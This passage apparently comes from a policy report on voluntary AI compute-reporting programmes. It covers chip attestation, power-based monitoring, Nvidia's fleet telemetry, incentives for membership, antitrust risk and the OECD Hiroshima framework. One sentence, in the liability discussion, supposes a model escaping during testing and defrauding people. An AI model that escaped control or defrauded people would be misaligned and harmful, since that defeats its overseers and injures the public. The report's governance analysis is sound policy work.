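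*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates this use as still needing research. It reports that the environments on AI chips did not yet support work spread over many chips, while the largest training runs use thousands. The environments were also designed to protect cloud customers from one another, and an owner with physical access to the chip might defeat them. However, chip-level attacks are hard to repeat across thousands of chips. According to the paper, commercial companies will probably try mainly software tricks, which signed firmware can in principle stop.

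*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) points out that attestation still requires the operator to trust the chip maker's keys and the verifier's independence. This matters most for Google, which designs most of its own AI chips and so would be chip maker, compute provider and developer at once. Its attestations would need an outside verifier with some independent assurance about the chips.

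Physical measurements could let outsiders check reports without relying on the chip maker. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a sensor outside the chip to record 23.4 hours of the electric current flowing into a GPU. The monitoring software needed recordings of the declared work but no examples of forbidden work. It detected all 188 episodes in which hidden training alternated with declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is weak evidence of the true rate, but if that rate held, separate monitors on 16,000 chips would raise about 1,800 false alarms an hour. An operator would then have to combine their readings or monitor only a sample of chips.

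The method also depends on a baseline recording that contains only the declared work. If the data centre's operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor may classify that training as normal and miss it later. An inspector would probably have to supervise the recording.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, software that data centre owners can choose to install, already combines several of these checks. Nvidia announced the software in 2025 and made it generally available under that name in 2026. Owners have a commercial reason to use it because it helps them find failing, overheated or idle chips, and it is free.

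The owner installs a small program on each server. The program sends telemetry, or routine measurements, to an online service run by Nvidia, covering how busy the chips are, their power use and temperature, their network connections and any errors. It cannot change how the chips work, and Nvidia has published its source code so that owners can see what it collects. The online service also carries out attestation every day or on request. It sends the chips' signed measurements to a separate Nvidia service, which compares them with reference values and returns a pass or a fail. Attestation works on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, supports only monitoring.

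According to a Reuters report in The Standard before the release, Nvidia's location software would estimate where a chip is from the delay when it communicates with Nvidia's servers. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip replies after two milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 600 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 300 kilometres away. An owner could add a delay to make a chip seem further away but could not make the signal faster. Real networks are slower and less direct, which makes the estimate rougher. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, for an accuracy of about 20 miles at best, which is often enough to identify the country a chip is in but not the building.

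The owner and Nvidia see the data. Owners can download reports, including the attestation results, and a programme could ask members to submit them. But a member could edit a report before passing it on, so it would be safer for the programme's operator to receive the results directly from Nvidia, with the member's consent. The operator would also need more than Fleet Intelligence now offers, because Nvidia describes it as covering the condition and use of chips and does not mention adding up the compute used in a particular training run.

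Nvidia says its Fleet Intelligence tool covered more than 100,000 data centre GPUs on 30 November 2026. Even if each counted as two H100-equivalents, they would amount to little more than 1% of the world total that The Decoder reported in January. Nvidia also announced on 30 November that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) based outside the US to use the tool, to help combat smuggling, but it gave no starting date. The tool will effectively stop being voluntary for any neocloud that risks losing its supply of chips by refusing.

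Companies that are under no obligation to use Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool may also adopt it to get access to chips. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American hardware supplier with customers in Malaysia, who says his company will adopt the tool if that helps it get approval for GPUs. Other governments may be less welcoming. China's cybersecurity regulator had already questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors, which the company strongly denies building.

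### Which checks suit a voluntary programme?

Ansari has published two surveys that rate governance tools for different settings, including one in which companies regulate themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* covers 20 hardware-level mechanisms that Ansari collected from research published between 2022 and 2026. Most of these suit self-regulation badly, because companies would have to modify chips or coordinate with each other. The text names four that a company could adopt alone:

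- using the data that compute providers already collect;
- attesting to workloads in a trusted execution environment;
- requiring internal approval, or a "licence", for large training runs;
- controlling access to cloud computing.

Only the first two are ways to check a report. The others let a company restrain itself or its customers.

*Beyond Training*, from September 2026, applies a similar method to 20 mechanisms for overseeing models in use. Ansari examined documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon's cloud business, and found that commercial products already supported 15 of the mechanisms. Ansari still found self-regulation to be the weakest of four settings. The table shows how many mechanisms received each rating.

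| Setting | Primary lever | Supporting | Irrelevant | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulation | 7 | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Agreements between countries | 5 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Industry self-regulation | 1 | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| Rules set by cloud platforms | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 |

The only primary lever under self-regulation is to let outsiders read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. This may reveal something about the model's behaviour, but it is not a check on compute. Token counting, one of the supporting mechanisms, is a check on compute. All four companies already count the tokens in each request, and a programme could ask members to report the totals as a rough measure of inference.

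The blocked mechanisms are attestation of inference in a trusted execution environment, certificates for individual outputs, and zero-knowledge proofs. A zero-knowledge proof would show mathematically that a particular model produced an answer, without revealing the model itself. Attestation therefore appears as a strong fit for self-regulation in April but as blocked in September.

The April paper considers whether a company could adopt a mechanism without a law, and attestation passes because chip makers already sell much of the hardware. The September paper considers whether outsiders could trust the result. It defines self-regulation as having no independent certifier, so the companies being checked would set the standards and nobody else could vouch for the attestation. According to the paper, accredited laboratories, independent auditors or a shared system for recognising signatures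 could raise the rating. The block would therefore apply to a voluntary programme controlled by its members, but not to one with an independent operator.

Both sets of ratings are largely one person's judgement. Ansari did not consult a panel of experts for the April ratings. For the September paper, a second person rated how ready seven of the 20 mechanisms were, agreeing exactly on five and differing by one step on the other two. Nobody repeated the ratings for the four settings. Ansari also searched the companies' documentation by keyword rather than reading it in full. The counts in the table are therefore less reliable than the argument about an independent certifier, which readers can judge for themselves.

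### Work that nobody declared

All of these checks start from something the member has declared. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall 2026) distinguishes correctness (known chips are being used as their owner says) from completeness (inspectors know about all the relevant chips). Even a perfect proof of correctness would not reveal a data centre that the owner never mentioned.

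Checks on known data centres also leave a smaller gap. A cluster of 16,000 chips has about 140 million chip-hours available in a year, and the hypothetical training run used 25 million of them. Even if attestation proved every detail of that run, 82% of the cluster's time would remain unexplained, enough for four more runs of the same size.

A full accounting of the site would close this gap. The member would assign every chip-hour to training, experiments, inference, maintenance or idle time, and the total would have to match the number of chips. To hide a run, the member would have to disguise it as something else, which the provider's usage data might reveal. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a more technical version, in which a verifier records a timestamped digital fingerprint of all data entering or leaving the data centre. If the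 verifier later asks, the owner has to show that the declared work accounts for the recorded traffic. The method is meant to rule out undeclared work in a known cluster and explicitly does not cover hidden clusters.

A chip register, such as the proposed OHGOOD, would help to find chips that members had not reported. Avellar and Grunewald note that inspectors can confirm the right chips are present only if they have a record of which chips should be there. An operator could use the register to see, for example, that a member owned or rented 40,000 chips but had accounted for only 16,000. The register would still miss chips sold before it began, chips from makers that had not joined, and rentals that a provider failed to report. Parshall proposes searching the electricity grid for the heavy, constant power use of hidden clusters, but a voluntary operator would struggle to get electricity data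 on companies that had not joined.

Until a register covers nearly all AI chips, the operator could confirm that a member had accounted for all the chips registered to it at named sites, but could not rule out that the member had carried out other large training runs.

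## Why would a responsible developer join?

A company with nothing to hide still has reasons to stay out of a voluntary compute programme. Its staff would have to write reports and deal with auditors, outsiders would hold details of its plans, and its competitors might do none of this. It will join if membership brings more than it costs:

reputation + regulatory benefits + access benefits > compliance + disclosure + lost speed

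Regulatory benefits might include fewer inspections or protection from lawsuits, and access benefits might include public contracts or computing power. The disclosure cost is the expected damage from a report leaking or somebody using a frank test result against the company. Reporting alone should cause little delay, but a developer whose next model will earn $100 million a month loses about $3 million for each day its release is delayed.

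The case for joining depends only on what membership would change for the developer. A careful developer tests its models and keeps compute records whether or not it joins, so membership does not add that work. Benefits it would also receive as an outsider are not a reason to join.

Suppose a careful company expects membership to bring it $6 million a year through a better reputation and $3 million through easier dealings with regulators. It expects compliance to cost $4 million, disclosure $5 million and lost speed $3 million, so joining would leave it $3 million a year worse off. A government considers offering AI developers contracts that would be worth $5 million a year to this company. The table shows the company's yearly gain or loss in millions of dollars.

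| Situation | If it stays out | If it joins | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contracts | 0 | −3 | Stays out |
| Contracts open to every developer | 5 | 2 | Stays out |
| Contracts reserved for members | 0 | 2 | Joins |

The contracts are worth the same in the last two rows, but they affect the decision to join only if companies outside the programme cannot get them. A company whose leaders cared enough about the programme's public purpose might accept the $3 million loss and join without any contracts. The programme's operator could not count on that, because leaders and budgets change.

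### Reputation as a club benefit

Political scientists have studied this problem mostly in environmental programmes, where companies promise to pollute less than the law allows. Potoski and Prakash (2013), in *Green Clubs*, treat such programmes as clubs that provide what economists call a club good, which many people can use at once but the owner can keep from outsiders, like a golf course. In a voluntary programme, the club good is the programme's name, which members can use without taking anything away from each other and other companies may not use.

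If a company announces on its own that it behaves well, outsiders often cannot check the claim, and the company can change its policy whenever it likes. A programme's rules are harder to change, and its members share the cost of making the programme's name known.

Stricter rules make membership better for a company's reputation but also more expensive. If the invented programme added site inspections, the company's reputational gain might rise from $6 million to $9 million while its compliance cost rose from $4 million to $10 million. Even with the reserved contracts, it would lose $1 million by joining. In *Government Clubs*, Coglianese and Nash find the same tension between attracting members and upholding standards in programmes run by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

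The value of membership also depends on how many developers join. Each new member helps make the programme better known, which benefits existing members, but membership does little to identify the leaders if everyone has joined. One compromise is to have tiers, as LEED, a certification scheme for green buildings, does with its four levels from Certified to Platinum. A compute programme could have a basic tier for developers that file training run reports and a higher one for those that also let the operator see their compute provider's records.

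Potoski and Prakash point out that companies also have to trust the operator. Once a member has invested in the programme and told its customers about it, it has a lot to lose by leaving, and the operator could take advantage by tightening the rules. This worry would be reasonable in a compute programme, because more efficient algorithms would force the operator to keep lowering its threshold. The operator could reassure companies by fixing in advance how the rules can be changed. The standards body ISO, for example, requires approval from two-thirds of the members that took part in developing a standard and three-quarters of all members voting.

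### Benefits with some evidence behind them

The best-documented benefit is lighter treatment by regulators. Innes and Sam (2008) studied 33/50, a programme in which the EPA asked companies to cut their releases of toxic chemicals. The EPA officially said participants would get no special treatment, but inspection rates fell by 6.6% for participants and rose by 8% for other companies, according to Potoski and Prakash's summary. These two figures alone do not show whether inspectors were rewarding membership or responding to lower pollution.

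In the European Union, relief from regulation was an important reason for companies to join the environmental scheme EMAS. Many US agencies, including the EPA, may not legally grant such relief in return for membership. The US also no longer has a federal compute-reporting order that could be relaxed for members of a compute programme. In the EU, the AI Act already requires large developers to calculate their training compute, so a regulator could save members some work by accepting the programme's report in the same format.

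Evidence also suggests that some customers care about membership. Potoski and Prakash cite a study in which women were more likely to buy clothes after learning that the makers belonged to a programme to reduce water pollution. The information had no effect on men, or on anyone shopping in outlet stores. Business customers may matter more. Companies in exporting countries were more likely to adopt ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, if it was common in the countries that bought their goods. Membership was also worth more to companies that had no other way of showing foreign customers how they behaved. By analogy, a little-known AI developer might gain more from joining than a famous one.

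All this evidence comes from outside AI. A factory's neighbours can see and smell its pollution, but few buyers of AI services have an opinion on how many operations went into training a model. The programme's operator would have to persuade buyers that compute reports matter before membership could help a developer sell its services.

### Benefits that are still only possible

The other benefits often suggested for members are plausible, but no compute programme exists in which anyone could measure them.

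**Sales and public procurement.** Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, expects AI developers to depend heavily on their reputations when they sell large-scale automation to companies, especially in regulated industries. A bank or hospital might ask for programme membership in its tender documents because that is easier than investigating each developer. A government could do the same for its contracts, which would give the programme's operator a benefit reserved for members, like the one that changed the decision in the example.

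A developer that could document its practices might get better insurance terms, because insurers dislike uncertainty. Ball recalls that American liability law became so unpredictable in the 1980s that vaccine makers, day-care centres and even municipalities struggled to get cover. However, an insurer would probably care less about the compute figure in a training run report than about the test results and safeguards in the other half.

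Potoski and Prakash include financial institutions among the audiences they expect to reward good conduct. But a large investor in an AI company can already demand confidential information as a condition of investing, so membership would give the investor something new only if the programme's operator had independently checked the company's figures.

**Recruitment.** Researchers who worry about AI risks may prefer to work for a member. Skilled staff are scarce, so such a preference would help members recruit, but membership may matter little to these researchers compared with salary, colleagues and access to chips.

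**Members could help set standards**, including how the programme counts compute, which can determine whether a developer has to report a particular model. The largest developers want a say in AI rules generally. *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called in June 2026 for a US-led coalition to set rules and standards. But an operator that gave members too much influence would lose credibility, and membership would then do less for a developer's reputation.

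A company that already records its compute in a standard form would have less to do if reporting became compulsory. The benefit depends on how likely such a law is and how closely it would follow the programme's rules. It is smaller for developers that sell in Europe, because they have already had to build most of the recording systems.

### Public compute as a reward

A government that owns computing facilities can offer access to them. In August 2022, Heim and Anderljung proposed this in *Future of Compute Review*, on behalf of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation based in Oxford. They were responding to the same British review as Whittlestone and colleagues, but earlier. They proposed that any British fund giving researchers computing power should have tiers, with more review for larger grants. Officials would consider scientific merit, practicability, and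 how well the researchers foresaw and prevented risks from their models.

Proponents argue that compute is limited, so the government has to choose between applicants anyway, and that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable and therefore need more care. The burden of review falls mainly on the projects that receive the most compute, and no applicant would have to give up anything it already had.

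A research fund that offers chips would suit universities and small companies, but it would do little to attract OpenAI or Google DeepMind, which already use far more chips than it is likely to offer. The largest developers have more trouble getting permission to build data centres than getting chips. Ball describes a suggestion that the US government relax its permitting rules for large computing clusters that meet strict cybersecurity requirements, and considers it achievable. A government could also make compute reporting a condition of the relaxed rules.

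### Protection from lawsuits

Ball's own proposal offers a more valuable reward. Developers that volunteered for oversight would gain immunity from tort lawsuits over harm that came from other people's misuse of their models. Without this immunity, a developer might have to pay for damage that a customer caused by misusing its model, because American tort law lets people who suffer harm sue those responsible. A legislature would create a government commission, which would license several private bodies to write safety and security standards. A developer could gain the immunity by choosing one of these bodies, meeting its standards and undergoing an audit every year.

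The protection would not apply if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It also would not cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, for example if a model escaped during testing and defrauded people. Consumer protection and civil rights law would still apply. A private body could withdraw the protection from a developer that broke its rules.

In the joining condition, the protection is worth the expected cost of the lawsuits it prevents. If the invented company faced a 1% chance each year of a $500 million judgment over misuse, protection would be worth about $5 million a year, the same as the reserved contracts.

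One objection is that victims would bear the loss. They could still sue the person who misused the model, but that person may be anonymous or have no money. Ball replies that telephone and electricity companies are not liable when customers misuse their services either, and that only about half of the money paid in tort cases reaches victims. The comparison with electricity is not fully convincing, because an AI developer can often see what customers are asking for and refuse. A certified developer would also gain no further legal protection by doing more than its certifier required.

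Ball is more concerned that developers will choose the most lenient certifier. The commission could discourage this by revoking a negligent certifier's licence, which would remove protection from every developer that used that certifier, including those that had done nothing wrong. Ball calls this a blunt instrument. Officials might therefore be reluctant to use it, particularly if one certifier covered most of the industry. Certifiers may also hire people who own shares in the companies they check, because much of the necessary expertise is in the AI companies. Ball suggests making staff sell such shares, or limiting the proportion of staff who come from the industry.

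A legislature could also offer weaker protection. It could limit full protection to incidents that caused, say, under $500 million in property damage, or it could tell courts to presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Ball accepts that some companies might not join for weaker protection.

No private operator could copy the scheme alone, because only a legislature or the courts can change who may sue whom. Ball also rejects compute as the basis for domestic AI governance and would judge the whole company instead, including its internal processes. The proposal is therefore useful here mainly as an example of a benefit large enough to influence a leading developer. A legislature could make compute reporting a condition of certification.

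### Keeping stricter law away

Companies may also join a programme to persuade the public that a law is unnecessary. The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled this motive in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). In their model, companies first choose how far to restrain themselves. Citizens then decide whether to organise and press for a law, which takes time and money. If they do, both sides try to influence what the law requires. Companies can prevent a campaign by restraining themselves just enough that citizens no longer find one worthwhile.

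Suppose a law would bring citizens benefits worth 10, and campaigning for it would cost them 3. They would gain 7 by campaigning, so companies can prevent the campaign by offering voluntary restraint worth at least 7 to them. If campaigning cost only 1, companies would have to offer 9. A more credible threat of law therefore leads companies to do more voluntarily. But if campaigning cost nothing, companies would have to offer the full 10 and would save little by acting first. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, who used membership of conservation groups to measure the threat, also found that American companies reduced toxic releases more where membership had grown.

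An individual company has a weaker motive to join than readers may infer from the model, because a company that stays out also escapes the law if the programme prevents it. Suppose the law would cost each developer $40 million a year. If a small developer's membership reduces the chance of the law by one percentage point, membership is worth only $0.4 million a year to that developer. For a large developer whose absence would make the programme look pointless, the reduction might be 20 points, worth $8 million a year. This fits Potoski and Prakash's observation that the companies with most to lose from an industry's bad reputation tend to take the lead, as happened with the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme.

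A government can encourage companies to join by announcing that it will legislate unless enough of them do so by a certain date. Each large company then knows that staying out might bring on the law. The announcement has to be believable, and one from the US federal government currently would not be. In September 2026, President Trump rejected the AI companies' calls for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). In the EU, a compute threshold is already in force, so companies cannot prevent it by joining.

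The motive makes some observers suspicious of all voluntary programmes. Potoski and Prakash agree that several environmental programmes imposed no real obligations and only improved companies' image. But they think a programme should be judged by whether it changes what companies do, since one that began as a way to avoid regulation can become more serious later. The operator's plans also affect who joins. Whittlestone and colleagues intended their British pilot as a first step towards compulsory reporting, so it would attract companies that wanted to prepare for a law and put off those that wanted to prevent one.

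### The antitrust risk

Cooperating on safety can be legally risky because antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that restrict competition. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development and so reduced the value of subscriptions. They want to represent paying subscribers across the US.

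The alleged agreement was made largely in public. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together, and leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google responded favourably the same day. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs object to competitors agreeing to slow down, not to a company doing so by itself. The court does not appear to have ruled on the claims by early December.

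Amodei had foreseen the problem. In his essay, he asked the US government to "issue a narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety, though the government would not necessarily take part in them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the idea of consistent federal safety requirements but did not think the companies had to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work.

An antitrust exemption does not seem close. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that some senators had tried to add one to a defence bill. The Trump administration dismissed the companies' request for a broad exemption as an attempt to protect the companies from competition, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Companies also have little official guidance. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026),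 a free-market policy group, complained in May that the antitrust agencies had withdrawn their 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors without replacing them. The agencies were working on new ones in July.

Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would help. Several mentioned business review letters, in which the Department of Justice tells companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan. One expert warned that industries have a long history of using safety to justify standards that restrict competition. Another doubted that agencies are allowed to weigh safety against competition, citing a Supreme Court decision against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had defended its ban on competitive bidding as a safety measure.

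The Chamber asked about companies slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities. A programme in which each developer separately reports its compute to an independent operator is much further from an illegal agreement, because no member promises to do less and none learns what the others plan. Ball also thinks an intermediary of this kind is necessary when AI companies share safety information.

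The antitrust risk would grow if members could read each other's reports. Competitors who saw a report filed a month before training began would learn when a new model was coming and roughly how large it would be, and could adjust their own plans to match. A membership rule that limited the size of training runs, or made developers wait for one another, would be closest to what the subscribers allege. An operator could avoid most of this by keeping forecasts to itself and publishing only industry-wide totals, after a delay. A cautious company's lawyers would probably still see some antitrust risk in joining, which the operator could reduce by obtaining a business review letter before recruiting anyone.

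## What does membership tell customers and regulators?

Membership can improve a company's reputation only if outsiders can infer something from it. In a 1973 paper about the job market, the economist Michael Spence explained when such inferences are possible. Employers cannot see how productive applicants will be, but they can see their qualifications. If productive people find it easier to earn a degree, employers can set the extra pay for graduates at a level that makes studying worthwhile only for productive people. The degree then identifies productive workers, even if the course taught them nothing useful.

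Buyers and officials likewise cannot see how careful an AI developer is, but they can see whether it has joined a programme. Membership is a separating signal, one that distinguishes careful companies from careless ones, under this condition:

careful company's cost < benefit of membership < careless company's cost

If the benefit exceeds both costs, careful and careless companies all join, so outsiders can't use membership to tell them apart. Economists call this pooling. If the benefit is below both costs, nobody joins.

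### When careless companies stay out

Suppose joining costs any company $2 million a year and brings it $5 million in reputation and sales. A careful company gains $3 million. A careless company also risks losing $20 million in business if the programme's checks expose it, so whether it joins depends on how likely exposure is.

| Chance of detection | Cost of joining | Expected loss from exposure | Total expected cost | Careless company's decision |
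|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $2 million | $6 million | $8 million | Stays out |
| 15% | $2 million | $3 million | $5 million | Could go either way |
| 10% | $2 million | $2 million | $4 million | Joins |

The dividing line is the benefit minus the cost of joining, divided by the loss from exposure, which gives (5 − 2) ÷ 20, or 15%. A larger loss would lower the line, so the operator could manage with weaker checks. But if a government added the reserved contracts from the previous section's example, worth $5 million a year, membership would bring in $10 million and the line would rise to 40%. Rewards that persuade careful companies to join also attract careless ones, so an operator that adds rewards also has to improve its checks.

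The checks must also rarely accuse careful companies by mistake, because a careful company that faced a 15% chance of a false and equally damaging accusation would have no reason to join either.

In practice the $5 million would fall, because a programme's name loses value as careless companies join. With a 10% chance of detection, they would keep joining until membership was worth only $4 million and they no longer gained from it. Careful members would then gain $2 million each instead of $3 million. With no chance of detection, the value would fall to $2 million and careful members would gain nothing. Careful companies therefore have a financial reason to want strict checks. Without them, those with good reputations of their own will probably leave first, since the programme's name adds least to theirs. A weak programme tends to attract the companies that most need its good name, a problem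 known as adverse selection.

### How much an outsider should infer

Few real programmes would separate careful companies from careless ones perfectly. In a hypothetical group of 200 companies, half are careful, so an outsider who knows nothing else about a company gives it a 50% chance of being careful. Ninety of the 100 careful companies join. The table shows what the outsider should conclude, depending on how many careless companies also join.

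| Careless companies that join | Total members | Chance that a member is careful | Chance that a non-member is careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 | 150 | 90 ÷ 150 = 60% | 10 ÷ 50 = 20% |
| 10 of 100 | 100 | 90 ÷ 100 = 90% | 10 ÷ 100 = 10% |

In the weaker programme, learning that a company is a member raises the estimate by only ten percentage points, while learning that it has not joined lowers it by thirty. A programme that most companies join may therefore be more useful for identifying doubtful non-members than for recommending members.

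The chance that a member is careful also depends on how common careful companies are to begin with. If only one company in five were careful, membership would raise the chance that a company is careful from 20% to about 27% in the weaker programme and to about 69% in the stronger one. These calculations are most useful for little-known companies. There are only a handful of leading developers, and a regulator or large customer will usually know much more about each of them than whether it belongs to a programme.

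### What a compute report shows about care

The worked example assumes that the programme's checks can expose carelessness, but a programme limited to compute would mostly check whether members had reported the right figures. A reckless developer can count its FLOP as easily as a careful one, and if it reports the total accurately, even a perfect audit of that total will find nothing wrong. Customers and regulators would learn that the developer keeps good records and lets outsiders see them, which is useful, but they would learn little about whether it tests for dangerous abilities or would delay a release after a bad result.

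*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) suggests asking how hard it is to send a signal successfully without doing what it is supposed to indicate. A company could very easily use compute reporting to signal that it is careful without being careful.

*Decoding Intentions*, a CSET policy brief, examines costly signals, which it defines as statements or actions that would bring the sender political, reputational or financial harm if it failed to keep its word. This risk makes them harder to fake. The brief covers governments as well as companies and distinguishes four kinds of costly signal. The last column of the table applies them to a compute programme.

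| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Example from CSET | Possible use in a compute programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | When it breaks a public promise | Public commitments to test AI models | Promising publicly to report every run above a threshold |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Large investments in testing facilities | Building the systems needed to record all chip use |
| Installment costs | In the future | Tools that account for the use of AI chips in data centres | Paying for an audit of chip-hours every year |
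| Reducible costs | At the start, but later conduct can offset the cost | Investments in more interpretable AI models | Paying a refundable deposit |

To separate careful companies from careless ones, the programme needs to cost careless companies more. If an expensive programme cost every member the same, it would mainly keep out small companies. The $2 million in the example is less than a day's income from a model that earns $100 million a month, so a large developer would hardly notice it, whether it was careful or not.

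An auditor who reads a member's test results and checks that its safeguards work, in addition to auditing its compute, has some chance of finding carelessness, as the worked example requires.

A deposit ties up the same amount of money for every company, but it is more expensive for a company that expects to lose it. Under OHGOOD, the chip register proposal described earlier, the deposit on a cluster of 16,000 chips would be $32 million. Losing five-eighths of it would cost an owner the $20 million in the example. Chip owners would lose money for false entries in the register, so the deposit would encourage accurate records but reveal little else about a company. To make the deposit indicate care, an operator would have to make the refund depend on conduct, such as completing promised safety tests.

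The report could also trigger other duties. Suppose members whose training runs exceed 10²⁶ FLOP have to run $6 million worth of tests for dangerous abilities and let an outsider confirm the results. A careful developer would have run these tests anyway, so membership still costs it only $2 million. A careless developer would have to pay $8 million for a benefit of $5 million, so it would stay out even if nobody was likely to expose its other failings. If it did join, it would at least have to run the tests. Because the compute figure determines who has to do the extra work, careless members would have a reason to underreport it, and the operator would need the means of checking described earlier.

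### Customers and regulators want different things

A hospital choosing an AI system wants evidence about the product, such as how often it misreads a prescription or whether it could leak patients' records. Knowing that the model took 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train does not help with either question. The hospital can learn something about the company from its membership, but has to guess from that how the company treats each product.

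Regulators also want to know which companies are careful, but membership gives them advance notice and working contacts that customers don't get. If several members forecast much larger training runs for next spring, officials have time to hire testers and to warn the agencies that deal with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Officials who have discussed a company's reports with its staff also know whom to call after an accident, and are less likely to misunderstand the answer.

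Neither of these depends on separating careful companies from careless ones. A forecast from a reckless developer is at least as useful to a government as one from a careful developer. If both kinds of company joined, the programme would therefore lose its value to customers but not to regulators. Customers would want the operator to keep careless companies out, while regulators would rather have them join and report. An operator could serve both by letting any developer file reports and giving a separate mark to members that pass an audit.

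Regulators would still be wrong to treat membership as proof that a company is careful. If 60% of members are careful, an agency that inspected members less often would relax its scrutiny of two careless companies for every three careful ones.

BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) discusses the US executive order of June 2026 and distinguishes voluntary review from accountability. Voluntary review lets government and industry exchange information and identify risks. Accountability usually also requires standards, transparency and independent evaluation. BBB National Programs runs self-regulation schemes for industry, so it has an interest in recommending them, but its distinction fits compute reporting well. A reporting programme with no audits could provide useful review without giving customers much reason to trust its members.

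### The Hiroshima reporting framework

A listing under the Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework, for example, means that a company or other organisation has voluntarily answered questions about how it manages AI risks, and that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, has published the answers. The OECD developed the framework at the request of the G7 group of large economies and launched it in February 2025. It is not a compute programme, and none of its seven sections is about compute, although they do cover risk assessment, security, incident management and research.

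*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) counts 24 reports filed by late November 2025. Nine came from Japanese organisations and seven from American ones. Canadian and German organisations filed two reports per country, and the other four came from South Korea, Israel, Denmark and Romania. Eighteen organisations had at least 250 employees, and three had fewer than ten. Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among those that reported. The framework therefore attracted several of the companies that matter most for compute governance and others that have little to do with it. TELUS Digital, for example, marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems.

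A listing certifies very little. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, explained at the launch that OECD staff would check that an organisation had answered every question and that its links worked, but not whether the answers were true. The OECD also does not regard a listing as an endorsement, or as certification that the organisation follows the code of conduct behind the framework. Since the reports are public, a journalist or former employee might expose a false answer, but the OECD is not looking for one. The chance of detection is probably well below the dividing line in the worked example.

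The answers were also hard to compare. Bogen and colleagues found that reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of specific models, and one focused on its models. Many questions covered whether an organisation did something, but not how. Most organisations did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned or were trying out, and few gave figures such as error rates. Some developers of large models, which face the most public scrutiny and could have given the most detail, mainly pointed to documents they had already published.

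As Bogen and colleagues point out, a company with better practices than its competitors gains little if readers of its reports cannot see the difference. Companies with worse practices have a reason to oppose changes that would make the reports easier to compare.

### What changed in version 2.0

The OECD launched a new version of the framework in late May 2026. Organisations submitted 31 reports between June and September, compared with 25 in all of 2025, according to *Inside AI risk management* (Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo, 2026). Several questions now combine tick boxes with written answers, so readers can count how many organisations report a practice and read how each one carries it out. The new version is also simpler for small companies and includes questions about AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence.

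These changes address comparison but not verification. To help with verification, Bogen and colleagues had recommended that reports show which parts an independent auditor has checked, who did it, when, and what they found. A company can tick a box even more easily than it can write a paragraph, so buyers should be cautious about treating the new format as stronger evidence than the old one.

Reporting also takes less work now for companies that follow European law. Ségerie and Salter (2026), in *Bridging frameworks*, report that 80% of the new version's questions concern matters that EU rules also cover, so a company can reuse much of the evidence it has prepared for the EU. In principle, this creates the kind of difference in effort that Spence's argument needs, because a company that has not done this work must start from nothing. But the difference only helps if somebody checks the answers,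 because inventing them also takes little effort.

Policymakers can still use the reports to decide where guidance is needed. *Governing agentic AI* (Russo and Choi, 2026) found that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy AI agents. Twenty of these 26 reported specific ways of identifying the risks from agents, but only eight described assessing the whole system, including the tools and data an agent can reach, and not just the underlying model. The gaps in the reports are probably more reliable evidence than the claims, because a company has little reason to leave out a good practice, though it may do so in haste.

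### Do buyers respond?

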